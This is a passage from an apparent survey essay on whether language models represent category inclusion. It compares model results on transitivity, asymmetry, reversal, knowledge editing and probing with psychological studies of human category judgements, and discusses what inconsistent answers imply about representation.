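- *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (2025) describes small models trained to answer questions about an ordering in their prompt. When the training questions covered only neighbouring items, the models made no transitive inferences. When they also covered items further apart, the models did.
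- *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reports further training of GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, on facts that followed consistent rules. Its accuracy at completing symmetric and inverse facts in context rose from 6–8% to about 38% after 30,000 examples and 99% after 50,000.
- In *Latent learning*, Lampinen and colleagues supplied a model with the relevant training text at test time, which let it answer the reversals it had failed from memory. If no training document had contained a fact together with its converse, accuracy was only about 12%.

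Large models were probably trained on enough examples of this kind in ordinary text. *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models two relationships among three entities and asked about a third relationship that followed from them. Sufficiently large models answered reliably in most of the 14 settings, and they could do the same with new names. The settings covered family trees, orderings, equivalence and interactions such as those in biological networks. The paper did not test category inclusion, but orderings, like inclusion, are transitive and asymmetric.

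Nonsense words may also make models look worse than they are. When Lampinen and colleagues replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense, Gemini became much less accurate at reversing facts in its prompt. Gemini may therefore reason better about categories with more natural names than the results for gruds and abmes suggest.

### Training only the new words

Fine-tuning can change the reasoning that a researcher wants to measure. Shaki and colleagues avoided this by adding new words to the vocabularies of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B and training only the vectors that represent those words, which left everything the models had learned about "subset" unchanged. If the models could answer new questions correctly with these vectors, their existing weights must already have been able to handle the relation.

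The training questions asked whether one new category was a proper subset of another, meaning strictly narrower. They described two chains of categories, in which each category fell under the next, and stated that the first category of one chain was not a proper subset of the last category of the other. It follows that the first category did not fall under any earlier member of the other chain either, because it would then also fall under the last one.

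In the minimal version, the models learned only these facts. A second version added contrasting examples of properties other than the one under test, to give the training data a better mix of true and false inclusions. The table gives accuracy for both versions, and a list of figures shows how it changed with the distance between two categories in a chain, from one to four steps for asymmetry and from two to four for transitivity.

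| Model and training | A category is not a proper subset of itself | Asymmetry | Transitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, minimal | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.59, 0.52, 0.42 |
| Llama, with contrasts | 0.45 | 0.65, 0.82, 0.89, 0.94 | 0.66, 0.63, 0.68 |
| Mistral, minimal | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.57, 0.50, 0.41 |
| Mistral, with contrasts | 0.56 | 0.73, 0.86, 0.93, 0.99 | 0.57, 0.54, 0.62 |

The balance of the training data explains Llama's score of 0.07 on the asymmetry questions, so the score need not mean that Llama took inclusion to be symmetric. About 95% of the minimal training data affirmed an inclusion, while every asymmetry question required a denial. A model that ignored the categories and denied inclusions as often as the training data did would score 0.05. Llama could not have scored this low by always saying yes, because some questions had the form "Is it wrong that...?", for which "yes" was the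 correct answer. It must have learned to affirm the relation however the question was worded.

The same bias produced high scores where the right answer was to affirm. For the relation "smaller than", the minimal training data contained only true statements. Llama scored between 0.97 and 0.99 on transitivity, where every conclusion was also true, and 0.01 on asymmetry. Neither score is strong evidence of how well it understood the relation.

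Contrasting examples make the asymmetry scores informative. A model that generally tended to deny inclusions would score the same at every distance, but Llama's accuracy rose from 0.65 for neighbouring categories to 0.94 for those four steps apart. The 0.65 alone is not clearly better than the 0.57 a model could get by matching the proportions in the training data.

Transitivity improved much less. Llama's scores of 0.63 to 0.68 are reliably above the 0.50 expected from guessing, but a model that inferred only a third of the answers and guessed the rest would score about the same. Llama was therefore much better at rejecting a reversed inclusion between distant categories than at working out which inclusions follow from a chain.

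Putting the facts in the prompt did not help. Both models scored about 0.50 on transitivity at every distance, while Llama scored 0.58 on asymmetry and Mistral scored 0.79. This result does not conflict with the success of larger models on similar problems, because both models are small and Shaki and colleagues did not let them write out their reasoning.

### Why a ranking is not enough

Distant categories were easier, which is odd because a chain of inferences gets longer with distance. Shaki and colleagues point out that people also compare two numbers faster and more accurately when the numbers are further apart. They suggest that a model places items roughly along a line, so small errors in position matter less for distant pairs.

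A ranking of this kind gives asymmetry and transitivity for free. Let $r_A$ be the rank of A, and suppose that a model puts A above B whenever $r_A - r_B$ is positive. It can't also put B above A. And because

$$r_A - r_C = (r_A - r_B) + (r_B - r_C),$$

it must put A above C if it puts A above B and B above C. Cheng and Lippl (2026), in *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*, prove that a simple model of neural network learning develops such ranks when it trains on neighbouring pairs. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.2 and Qwen3.5 models with 1 to 4 billion parameters on invented rankings of sports teams and poker hands. The models successfully inferred the order of pairs they had not seen.

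Han and McClelland got a much worse result with larger models in *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don't*. They fine-tuned three models with about 70 billion parameters on a made-up ranking of five famous Americans by skill at chess. The models learned every training statement perfectly but were at chance when the two names appeared in the opposite order. They did only moderately well on pairs with one or two people between them in the ranking.

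The likely reason is that Han and McClelland always presented each pair in the same order, while Cheng and Lippl's training data contained both orders. Every transitive question in the chess study also required at least one reversal, so some failures on those questions may come from the reversal rather than from transitivity. Han and McClelland also used a form of fine-tuning that changes fewer parameters and generally did worse than full fine-tuning in Cheng and Lippl's experiments.

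Rankings that models learn can also become unreliable when the training data contains an exception. Cheng and Lippl taught models a ranking of nine teams in which the sixth beat the fourth, so the fourth, fifth and sixth formed a loop. The models still mostly ranked the three teams above the loop correctly relative to each other, and likewise the three below it. They were unreliable when comparing a team above the loop with one below it, and some consistently put the seventh team above the third. Strict inclusion allows no such loops, but a careless or ambiguous sentence in a training text could create one.

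A more basic problem for category inclusion is that a ranking compares every pair of items, while many pairs of categories are unrelated. Suppose spaniels have rank 1, dogs 2 and mammals 3, and each category falls under every category with a higher rank. Fish would then fall under mammals if their rank were below 3, and mammals would fall under fish if it were above 3. If it were 3, dogs would fall under fish.

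Assigning each category two numbers would solve this example. One category would fall under another only if both of its numbers were lower. With spaniels at (1, 1), dogs at (2, 2), mammals at (3, 3) and fish at (4, 0), the three inclusions among spaniels, dogs and mammals still hold, and fish are now unrelated to all of them.

Shaki and colleagues found a hint that Llama's new vectors shared the weakness of a single line. They averaged the vectors from ten training runs and plotted them in two dimensions. Narrower categories lay to the right of the broader ones that included them. But one category also lay to the right of another that did not include it, although the training data explicitly ruled out that inclusion. A two-dimensional plot omits most of the information in the vectors, so the model may have represented the difference elsewhere.

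### BERT on symbolic facts

Kassner, Krojer and Schütze (2020) had already shown how hard it can be to teach a model that a relation runs one way. In *Are Pretrained Language Models Symbolic Reasoners Over Knowledge?*, they trained BERT from scratch on facts made of invented symbols. Each fact consisted of an entity, a relation and another entity. Half of the 500 relations were symmetric, like "is married to", and the other half linked entities at random. BERT filled in the missing converses of symmetric facts with 98% precision.

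BERT had not learned which relations were symmetric, though. When the researchers gave it a fact with a random relation in reverse, it almost always supplied the original entity. If one of those relations had been inclusion, BERT would have violated asymmetry for nearly every pair.

Kassner and colleagues thought this was unfair to BERT, because nothing in its training data indicated that a relation was not symmetric. They therefore added relations whose facts never appeared in reverse, even though the same entities occurred in both positions. BERT wrongly reversed 85% of the held-out facts from these relations.

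Contrasting examples helped Llama and Mistral far more than BERT. One difference is that their training data contained explicit denials, while BERT's only omitted certain facts. Llama and Mistral had also learned from ordinary text, where most relations run one way.

BERT did better at applying a category's properties to its members. If the training data linked being a mammal with having hair and a neocortex, BERT could fill in those properties for other mammals with 81% precision. But its precision at combining two facts into a third was only 0.01%. This rose to as much as 76% when the researchers sorted the entities into groups of ten whose members all had the same relations. As in Lampinen and colleagues' hierarchy, a rich structure made inference easier, perhaps because BERT could rely on what similar entities had in common.

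### Changing one membership

Another approach is to keep the real categories and change one fact. If a model now classifies a Siamese as a kind of dog, it should also answer that a Siamese barks. *TAXI* (Powell, Gerych and Hartvigsen, 2024) made 976 such changes to Llama-2-7B, covering animals, plants, foods, drinks, vehicles and musical instruments. It compared three methods: fine-tuning, ROME, which makes a targeted change to the model's weights, and a prompt that began "Imagine that a Siamese was a kind of dog".

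They then asked multiple-choice questions about properties, with the old property among the wrong answers. A Siamese that becomes a dog should bark instead of meowing, but it should still have fur.

| | Unedited | Fine-tuning | ROME | Prompt | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the new category | 3% | 98% | 78% | 100% | |
| Correct on properties that should change | 14% | 23% | 43% | 47% | 86% |
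| Correct on properties that should stay | 78% | 73% | 76% | 91% | 91% |

After fine-tuning, the model said that a Siamese is a dog, but it did no better than guessing (about 25%) on the properties that should follow. With the prompt, the model always accepted the new category but still got more than half of those properties wrong.

ROME looks slightly worse than the prompt only because some of its changes failed. If the model kept its original 14% accuracy after those failures, its accuracy after successful changes was about 51%:

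$$\frac{0.43 - 0.22 \times 0.14}{0.78} \approx 0.51.$$

By this estimate, changing the weights carried a new membership through to its consequences about as well as stating it in the prompt.

The comparison with people is a little unfair because their instructions, unlike the model's prompt, explained that an imagined member of a category inherits the category's properties. The instructions gave the example of a parrot that becomes a fish and so has scales. As in BeliefBank, many of the properties also have exceptions, so a wrong answer does not always violate strict inclusion.

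Powell and colleagues also tested the valid converse by asking the model to complete sentences such as "One type of cow is a ___" after it had learned that a Labrador is a cow. Fine-tuning succeeded 5% of the time and ROME 10%. The prompt succeeded every time, but Powell and colleagues suspect the model was just repeating the name from the prompt.

Later editing methods still don't reliably update the facts that follow from an edit. Researchers often test them on RippleEdits, a 2024 benchmark by Cohen and colleagues that changes individual facts and checks related ones, though it is not specifically about categories. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) reports that typical methods updated about 63% of the facts that should have changed, but also disturbed about 65% of those that should have stayed the same.

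Results on logical consequences are probably worse than the 63% suggests. *SUIT* (2025) tested three editing methods on 100 changes to well-known facts, and they got only 19% to 26% of the logical consequences right. Two of them always succeeded when the question only used another name for the subject. *ChainEdit* (2025) also calls logical consequences the hardest part of the benchmark, and uses logical rules to find what else an edit should change. Like BeliefBank's solver, these rules can make the answers more consistent without showing that the model can draw the inference itself.

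## How consistent people's category judgements are

In the tests described so far, every broken rule counts against the model. This is fair only if people who know the words mostly follow the rules themselves, but psychologists have found since the 1970s that people often break them.

Some of this inconsistency comes from people changing their minds. McCloskey and Glucksberg, in *Natural categories* (1978), had 30 students judge 540 pairs, such as apple and fruit, in two sessions. The students were consistent about typical members (chairs as furniture) and unrelated things (cucumbers as furniture), but often changed their minds about cases in between, such as bookends. Someone who wavers about bookends will sometimes break transitivity by chance, without holding contradictory views at any one moment.

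### Car seats, chairs and furniture

Hampton (1982), in *A demonstration of intransitivity in natural categories*, looked for systematic contradictions. He chose five possible kinds of furniture (chairs, beds, lamps, shelves and cases) and 16 objects for each, such as a car seat or a deck-chair for chairs. Twenty students rated whether each object was a chair, bed and so on, and then whether the objects and the five kinds were furniture. In a second experiment, 22 other students judged 121 objects in eight broad categories, including tools, sports and pets.

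Hampton took the cases where a student accepted that, say, chairs are furniture. In 22% of them, the student also accepted the object as a chair but denied that it was furniture. The figure in the second experiment was 21%. The conditional violation rate is higher, because it leaves out the cases where the student did not think the object was a chair in the first place:

$$\frac{287}{561+287} \approx 34\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{509}{889+509} \approx 36\%.$$

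These are not natural rates, because Hampton picked the objects to produce contradictions. By his own intuitions, a quarter of the objects should have done so. But for most of the categories the contradictions clustered on the same objects, so they weren't slips. Half of the 20 students accepted a car seat as a chair but rejected it as furniture. All 17 students who classed birds as pets said that a vulture is a bird but not a pet. At the end of the second experiment, after judging all the counterexamples, the students rated the narrower categories again. Hampton found no sign that they had become less willing to class birds as pets.

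### Properties that people don't carry across

If every member of a category has some property, so does every member of a narrower category inside it. In *Categorical Inference Is Not a Tree*, Sloman (1998) tested whether people apply this rule, using five experiments with arguments such as "all electronic equipment has parts made of germanium, therefore all stereos do". Participants often failed to apply it even though they agreed that stereos are electronic equipment, and even when the wording made clear that the statement covered every case. They tended to judge the arguments by how similar the two categories were.

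Jönsson and Hampton (2006), in *The Inverse Conjunction Fallacy*, point out that the effect disappeared in one of these experiments, where Sloman stated the inclusion in the argument. People evidently know some inclusions but don't use them until reminded, much like the models that could classify a dog as a mammal but made errors when a scene required that fact.

Jönsson and Hampton's own experiments used familiar properties. Students judged sentences such as "All sofas have back rests" and "All uncomfortable handmade sofas have back rests". If the plain sentence is true, the modified one must be true too. In one experiment, each student saw both versions of 14 sentences, with the two versions about 18 sentences apart. In another, the two versions appeared side by side. The last row of the table shows the baseline for unlinked answers, calculated from their counts.

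| | Far apart | Side by side |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs where the student accepted the plain sentence | 210 of 278 | 382 of 529 |
| Share of those where the student denied the modified one | 27% | 17% |
| Share expected if the two answers were unlinked | 37% | 36% |

The students' answers were therefore linked, but only weakly when the sentences were far apart. Even that link may be partly spurious, since some sentences are plainly true in both versions. The order of the sentences made no significant difference. Students who had already denied that all uncomfortable handmade sofas have back rests still agreed that all sofas do.

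The side-by-side result is less secure. A separate group had doubted that six of the 28 modified phrases named real subclasses. For example, they doubted that all "futuristic fruit wagons" are wagons. Without those six phrases, students accepted the plain sentence and denied the modified one in 9% of all pairs. They denied the plain sentence and accepted the modified one, which is logically consistent, in 4%. The difference was no longer clearly significant.

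But presenting the sentences together didn't always help. When Jönsson and Hampton asked which version was more likely to be true, students chose the plain one 46% of the time and called the two equally likely 50% of the time. The plain sentence can't be more likely, because if it is true, the modified one must be true too.

### Similarity, shifting senses and generic statements

Hampton explains the car seat judgements by proposing that people judge membership by similarity to a typical member, which isn't a transitive relation. Suppose two shared features are enough for one thing to count as a kind of another. A chair counts as furniture because it has legs and is found in homes, like typical furniture. A car seat counts as a chair because it has a back and people sit on it. But the car seat has no legs and isn't found in homes, so it doesn't count as furniture.

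Later work supports the view that people judge category inclusion by comparing features, rather than by storing a tree of categories and reasoning up it. *Semantic Memory Redux* (Murphy, Hampton and Milovanovic, 2012) reports that when people learned entirely new taxonomies, the results fitted feature comparison better than a stored hierarchy.

Similarity explains how people arrive at such answers. Whether the answers contradict each other depends on how people understood the sentences, and the contradiction could disappear in two ways.

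One possible explanation for inconsistent category judgements is that a word changes its sense between questions, as "bat" can. Someone may call a car headlight a lamp because it gives light, and call lamps furniture while thinking of the kind that stands in a living room, yet deny that a headlight is furniture.

Hampton checked for this with the 44 objects on which between a quarter and three quarters of the students had broken transitivity. If "lamp" was ambiguous, students who kept to the household sense throughout should have denied both that a headlight is a lamp and that it is furniture. Students rejected an object at both levels 230 times and accepted it at both 232 times. For most objects, students gave mainly one of these patterns, so Hampton concluded that shifts of sense could account for no more than half of the objects. His check covers only the middle word, such as "lamp". People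 may also use "furniture" in a stricter sense for a car seat than for chairs.

The other explanation is that the statements were generic, meaning they describe a kind without claiming anything about every member. For example, "birds fly" is true even though penguins don't. Hampton thinks his students took "chairs are furniture" this way, as typically true, and he denies that they were inconsistent. He expected most of them would have said no if asked whether *all* chairs are furniture, given the counterexamples.

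A generic statement doesn't mean "most", either. In another study, Jönsson and Hampton observe that people accept "birds lay eggs" but not "birds are female", although more birds are female than lay eggs. A generic statement about birds implies nothing about any particular bird, so a test that treats one as a premise will mark consistent answers as contradictory.

Students still gave conflicting answers when Jönsson and Hampton's sentences began with "all", which ought to close this loophole. "Every single" and "100%" worked no better. With each wording, students accepted 10 to 15 percentage points fewer of the modified sentences than of the plain ones. Perhaps people use all these expressions loosely. *Thinking Intuitively* (Hampton, 2012) describes a 2011 study by Leslie, Khemlani and Glucksberg in which people could still judge "all ducks lay eggs" to be true, although male ducks don't.

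If "all" means "nearly all", then "all sofas have back rests" can be true despite a few strange sofas without them, and the answers don't contradict each other. Jönsson and Hampton reply that loose usage doesn't explain why the answers improved when the two sentences were shown side by side. They also considered whether students denied sentences about "jungle ravens" because they doubted that such birds exist, but the effect was no larger in cases where existence was doubtful.

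Their preferred explanation is again similarity. A back rest is central to the idea of a sofa but not to that of an uncomfortable handmade thing, so it counts for less when people combine the two ideas. A student who took "all" strictly and judged this way did contradict themselves.

Hampton's students probably weren't inconsistent about inclusion, because nobody had explicitly asked them about it, but at least some of Jönsson and Hampton's students probably were.

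### Turning "all A are B" around

False conversion means inferring "all B are A" from "all A are B". Psychologists have long suspected that it causes people's mistakes in syllogisms, arguments that draw a conclusion from two premises with words such as "all", "some" and "no". Judging by similarity would encourage false conversion, because two categories share the same features whichever one comes first. Hampton notes that theories based on comparing features often need an extra assumption to avoid implying that birds are robins.

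If all spaniels are dogs and no terriers are spaniels, it follows that some dogs are not terriers. *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models as Soft Reasoners* (Bertolazzi, Gatt and Bernardi, 2024) cites a review of six studies in which only 1% of people's answers to problems of this form were correct. False conversion could explain this, since someone who reads "all spaniels are dogs" as "all dogs are spaniels" will conclude that no terriers are dogs. But someone who merely picks a conclusion with "no" in it because a premise has one will give the same answer, so the 1% isn't clear evidence of false conversion.

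Bertolazzi and colleagues compared the review's averages for people with the scores of Pythia and LLaMA models on all 64 combinations of premises. The models reasoned step by step and chose among nine answers, including "nothing follows". When a conclusion followed, people gave a correct one 45% of the time. LLaMA-2 roughly matched this and LLaMA-3 did better. When nothing followed, people recognised this 41% of the time, and the best model did so 32.5% of the time.

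The models also tended to do badly on the same problems as people, and most did worse when the valid conclusion was false in the real world. The 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3's answers were consistent with copying quantifiers from the premises. Five worked examples in the prompt did not help it recognise when no conclusion follows, even when the examples had exactly the same form as the problem. Fine-tuning on syllogisms made of nonsense words brought it close to a perfect score. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to the abilities of late-2026 models.

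False conversion is almost the opposite of the reversal curse. A person who makes a false conversion accepts a reversed statement that doesn't follow from the original, even with the original in view. A model with the reversal curse fails to retrieve a reversed statement that does follow, but this failure largely disappears when the original is in the prompt. A high rate of one error therefore doesn't imply a low rate of the other, and a test has to measure both.

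### People and models on the same sentences

Cao and colleagues made the most direct comparison, recruiting 48 people online to fill the same 10,507 gaps as the models. Four people saw each sentence, and each could type up to five words. The researchers pooled the answers, ranked the words by how often people gave them, and scored the resulting list the same way as a model's.

| Measure | People | Best model |
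|---|---|---|
| Soundness, opposites | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| Soundness, the other five relations | 0.54 to 0.75 | typically about 0.30 |
| Completeness, the other five relations | 0.38 to 0.50 | below 0.25 |
| Each word brings up the other, opposites | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| Each word brings up the other, synonyms | 0.65 | 0.34 |
| Pairs of relations told apart, out of 30 | 21.3 | 12.3 |

Hypernymy is one of the "other five" relations. For most relations, even the best model's soundness was less than half of people's. The last row shows an estimate of how many pairs of relations, such as hypernyms and opposites, the answers distinguished on average.

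People also fell well short of a perfect score, which suggests that the answer key is missing many reasonable answers. About 12% of the words they typed were not in the key for any relation. Missing answers can't account for the models' shortfall, though, because people's words for a sentence were all outside the key only 3.8% of the time, compared with 22.3% for the best model.

Pooling probably raises people's scores a little, because the top word is the most common answer among four people, so one person's odd answer drops out. The scores also measure accuracy rather than consistency. They don't show how often a single person who puts robins under birds and birds under animals would refuse to put robins under animals.

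### What a fair test needs

Strict inclusion is a fair standard for questions that clearly ask about it, such as "Is every spaniel a dog?", but "Are lamps furniture?" doesn't clearly ask whether every lamp is furniture. A tester can keep a word's meaning fixed by defining it and repeating the definition wherever the word appears, so that "lamp" either always includes headlights or never does.

The quantifier has to be explicit too, but "all" isn't always enough, so the tester can also ask whether there are any exceptions. Someone who agrees that all chairs are furniture and also that some chairs aren't is using "all" loosely. If they then say that a car seat is a chair but not furniture, the tester shouldn't count that as a failure of transitivity. The same check would work on a model.

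Typical and atypical members need separate scores, because an average can hide frequent inconsistency on atypical members. If a model broke transitivity for 2% of typical members and 34% of atypical ones, and 90% of the test items were typical, its overall rate would be about 5%.

A human baseline should come from individuals who answer the same questions as the model, and who answer some of those questions twice to show how much their answers change. The questions must also be presented to people and the model in the same way. Jönsson and Hampton's students contradicted themselves less when they could see both sentences, so a model that answers each question in a fresh conversation faces a harder test of consistency than a person who sees both on one page.

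## Whether inconsistent answers show that inclusion is not represented

A model may represent category inclusion even if its answers break transitivity on a fair test, in which the questions define every term and rule out exceptions. The argument that such a model has no representation of inclusion, and has only learned which words tend to go together, depends on premises that are all open to doubt.

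### The argument and its premises

The argument runs as follows:

1. If a system represents inclusion, its answers respect what follows from inclusion, unless something interferes.
2. The model's answers do not respect what follows from inclusion.
3. Nothing interferes.
4. Therefore, the model does not represent inclusion.

The conclusion must be true if the premises are, so any dispute is about the premises.

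Testers can check directly whether a model's answers respect what follows from inclusion, but not every failure is relevant to whether the model represents inclusion. The reversal curse is a failure to retrieve a fact, not a contradiction, so it doesn't support the argument against representation in the way that a violation of transitivity does.

It is much harder to establish that nothing else is causing the contradictions. They could come from a blank that either "dog" or "mammal" could fill, a word with two meanings, a bias towards answering "yes", or a long description that obscures the relevant object. A tester can remove these causes one at a time but can't know that the list is complete. If the contradictions persist after every change, it becomes more likely, but not certain, that the model does not represent inclusion.

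If a system represents inclusion, its answers should respect the relation, but this claim doesn't specify how reliably. Suppose a model derives every answer from a flawless hierarchy, but random slips then reverse 10% of its answers. In true chains of inclusions, it rejects 10% of the conclusions whose premises it accepts. A model that has memorised nine tenths of a list of inclusions has the same violation rate. The transitivity score alone therefore can't distinguish a perfect hierarchy with occasional slips from a list with gaps.

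Asking a question again can help distinguish a missing inclusion from a random slip. A model that lacks the inclusion gets the same conclusion wrong every time, while a model that slips at random one time in ten corrects nine tenths of its errors on the second attempt. The tester has to reword the question, because many models give the same answer to the same prompt, and the new wording may cause new errors. BERT named the right hypernym for many singular nouns but not for their plurals, so at least some of its failures were not due to missing inclusions.

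### Stored pairs and a general relation

"Represent" can mean two things. In the weaker sense, a model represents inclusion if it has stored particular cases, such as that spaniels are dogs or that dogs are mammals. In the stronger sense, it has a general relation of inclusion that it can apply to any two categories, including new ones, and use to draw inferences. The difference is like that between memorising some sums and knowing how to add.

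The argument fails for the weaker sense, in which a model has only memorised a list of inclusions. The entries in such a list are independent, so we shouldn't expect them to be transitive. A contradiction then means only that at least one entry is missing or wrong. Inconsistent answers can be evidence against a general relation, but they don't show that a model has failed to learn that spaniels are dogs.

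The philosopher Gareth Evans proposed a similar requirement for thought in general, which he called the generality constraint. As *The generality of particular thought* explains it, anyone who can think that *a* is F must also be able to think that *a* is G, and that *b* is F, for some reasonable range of things and properties. Someone who can think that spaniels are dogs and that salmon are fish should therefore be able to entertain the thought that salmon are dogs, even if they reject it.

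This constraint concerns which thoughts someone can have, and a person could satisfy it and still reason badly. A system would violate it if it could handle "dog" only in sentences about spaniels and poodles, but not merely by breaking transitivity. Philosophers disagree about how strict the constraint should be. *The generality of particular thought* objects to two arguments for Evans's strong version and defends a weaker one, so anyone who argues that models lack concepts because they generalise imperfectly has to say how much generality a concept needs.

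### Five rival explanations

At least five explanations could account for a model's inconsistent answers about categories:

- *Unlinked pairs.* The model has stored many inclusions separately.
- *Similarity or frequency.* The model judges how alike two categories are, or which word is more common, instead of whether one includes the other.
- *A relation not always used.* The model has a general relation, but some tasks don't bring it into play.
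- *Shifting senses.* The model applies the relation correctly, but to different meanings of a word in different questions.
- *Response bias.* The model leans towards "yes" or "no" whatever the categories are.

The table gives what each would predict if it were the whole explanation. Similarity and frequency have separate rows because their predictions differ sharply.

| Explanation | Transitivity | Asymmetry | Valid converses | Invented words | Facts in the prompt |
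|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlinked pairs | Broken as often as the model rejects true conclusions in general | Accepting an inclusion has no effect on the answer to its reverse | Right only if training covered that direction | Right only for facts stated in training | Help only with the fact stated |
| Similarity | Broken for atypical members and distant categories | Broken for every accepted inclusion | Accepted, along with false swaps | Depends on what the words have in common | Little help with atypical members |
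| Frequency | Never broken | Never broken | Right if the broader word is more common | Depends on how often each word appeared | Little help |
| Relation not always used | Broken mainly in complicated tasks | Respected in simple questions | Right if the question names both categories | Right in simple questions | Large gains once the missing step is stated |
| Shifting senses | Broken when a word in the chain is ambiguous | Broken mainly for ambiguous words | Right if the sense stays fixed | Respected, if each word has one meaning | Definitions help |
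| Response bias | Rarely broken with a bias to "yes", often with a bias to "no" | Often broken with a bias to "yes", rarely with a bias to "no" | With a bias to "yes", accepted along with false swaps | Same bias | Same bias |

The frequency row describes a model that always places the rarer word under the more common one. Such a model in effect ranks all the words, and a ranking is transitive and asymmetric. It would classify mammals as dogs but not dogs as mammals, which is wrong but not inconsistent. The problem would show up when it also placed fish under dogs, which breaks disjointness. Reliance on frequency can therefore explain many errors on inference tests, but on its own it can't explain why a model breaks transitivity.

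Similarity alone doesn't explain the asymmetry results. A model that relied only on similarity would accept the reverse of every inclusion it accepts, but GPT-4 gave the right answer in both orders for most part-whole pairs. Llama-3-8B also got better at rejecting reversed inclusions between invented categories when the categories were further apart in the chain. The BERT model trained on invented symbols wrongly reversed 85% of one-way facts, which is the closest result to what similarity alone would produce.

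For facts that models learn through fine-tuning, the evidence favours unlinked pairs, with some help from association. Autoregressive models that learn a fact in one direction mostly can't retrieve it in the other, and Coda-Forno and colleagues found that the internal vectors for the two directions were far apart. Gemini did very poorly when it had to infer everything about a new category from its parent alone. Ravichander, Hovy and colleagues (2020) examined the effect of BERT's original training in *On the Systematicity of Probing Contextualized Word Representations*. When Wikipedia contained a sentence of the form "[noun] is a [hypernym]", BERT picked the right hypernym out of nine 78% of the time, compared with 68% for all the nouns tested. They suggest that BERT may mostly be retrieving statements it has seen. But the gap is only about ten points, and nouns that appear in such sentences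 may be easier for other reasons.

The results are different when the facts are in the prompt. GPT-3 could nearly always reverse such a fact, and Gemini did much better on syllogisms about invented words. A list of stored pairs can't explain correct inferences about words the model has never seen. These models must have something more general, at least when the prompt contains the relevant statements.

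Response bias clearly affects some scores, such as Macaw's, but it can't explain why Llama rejected reversed inclusions more reliably between distant categories.

Shifts in word sense probably explain less of the inconsistency in models than in Hampton's students. In the students, they could explain up to half of the contested objects. Models still make many errors on invented words with a single meaning. Definitions helped the chat models that Ji and colleagues tested, but mostly with technical terms such as "defoliation", where the problem was more likely unfamiliarity than ambiguity.

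### Competence and performance

The idea that a model represents category inclusion but doesn't always use it draws on the distinction in linguistics between competence and performance. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, describes competence as what a system knows and performance as what it does when prompted to express that knowledge. For example, a native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim".

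Two examples show how to tell the difference. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't expect them to fall, but they also have poor control of their hands. In experiments, they stared longer at objects that seemed to float than at supported ones, so they apparently knew that unsupported objects fall. A chimpanzee raised among English speakers doesn't learn to speak, but that could be because of its vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught American Sign Language to a chimpanzee called Nim. He learned some signs but never mastered the grammar, which makes a lack of competence more likely.

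Gap-filling resembles the babies' toys because it makes a model choose between "dog" and "mammal" when it might accept both. The questions about scenes and pictures may be another such case, since several models did better when asked about inclusion directly.

Someone who holds that a model represents inclusion can attribute any failure to interference, so the explanation is useful only if it predicts which change will remove the errors. Such predictions have had mixed success. A complete taxonomy in the prompt fixed only some of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's errors about bird species, and Llama-2 often failed to apply a new category's properties even when the prompt stated the new membership.

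Comparisons with people can also make a model look less competent than it is. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against "anthropofabulation", scoring machines against an inflated idea of what humans can do. Half of Hampton's first group of students broke transitivity for car seats, so if that were enough to show that someone lacks the concept of inclusion, those students would lack it too.

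### Taxonomy against similarity

Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2025), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, tested directly whether models use taxonomy or similarity. They asked four chat models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, questions such as whether robins are daxable given that birds are daxable. In half of the 4,032 pairs, one category included the other. The other half paired categories that did not include each other and were either similar (bee and bird) or very different (cabinet and bird).

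The models gave the right answer for 79% to 90% of the pairs, depending on the model and on how the researchers measured similarity. On average, they leaned towards "yes" for members of a category even when similarity was low, and usually leaned towards "no" for non-members even when it was high. Within both groups, though, a "yes" was more likely when similarity was higher. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that both taxonomy and similarity affect the answers.

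Some of the effect of similarity may be reasonable. The prompt used "birds are daxable" rather than "all birds are daxable", so a model that is less likely to apply the property to penguins may be treating the sentence as a generalisation with exceptions, as people often do. That wouldn't explain why a model is more likely to extend the property to bees than to cabinets, neither of which are birds.

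Rodriguez and colleagues then looked for the part of each model's internal vectors that determines whether it treats one category as falling under another. As in the MoNLI experiments on BERT, they copied this part from one question to another, but they trained a method to find it. Copying it from the question about birds and robins to one about birds and orchids should make the model answer that orchids are daxable.

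With similarity scores based on human judgements, the copied part had the expected effect 80% to 85% of the time at the best location, but only 63% to 67% of the time on the difficult pairs (dissimilar members and similar non-members). The researchers infer that the models' representations of taxonomy and similarity are "fundamentally entangled".

That inference is stronger than the results support. The drop was only 3 to 5 points when the similarity scores came from word use instead of human judgements. A model's own mistakes could also cause a drop, because copying its internal state from a question it got wrong would copy the mistake too. Gemma-2-9B answered 85% of the pairs correctly. If about half of the pairs were difficult and all its errors were among them, it would have been right on only 70% of the difficult ones, which is close to the 67% success rate.

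### What internal measurements can check

These interventions are more informative than an ordinary probe. A probe only reads a model's vectors, so it can detect which of two words is broader from information that has no effect on the model's answers.

A probe may also succeed without finding the relation at all. Ravichander and colleagues trained probes on BERT's vectors for pairs of words and asked whether one was a hypernym of the other:

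| Words in the test | Accuracy with BERT's vectors | Accuracy with simple word vectors |
|---|---|---|
| New nouns, familiar hypernyms | 92.8% | 62.5% |
| New nouns, new hypernyms | 58.5% | 58.2% |

Guessing would score 50%. The simple vectors, which give a word the same numbers in every sentence, did about as well as BERT's when both words were new.

The nouns fell under only nine hypernyms, such as "bird", "tool" and "tree". With familiar hypernyms, a probe could score well by learning one test for birds, another for tools and so on, without learning a test that works for every pair. Those separate tests would not help with a new hypernym, which is consistent with the fall to 58.5%. However, the probe can have trained on at most eight hypernyms before judging a new one, so its failure may reflect this narrow training more than a limitation of BERT.

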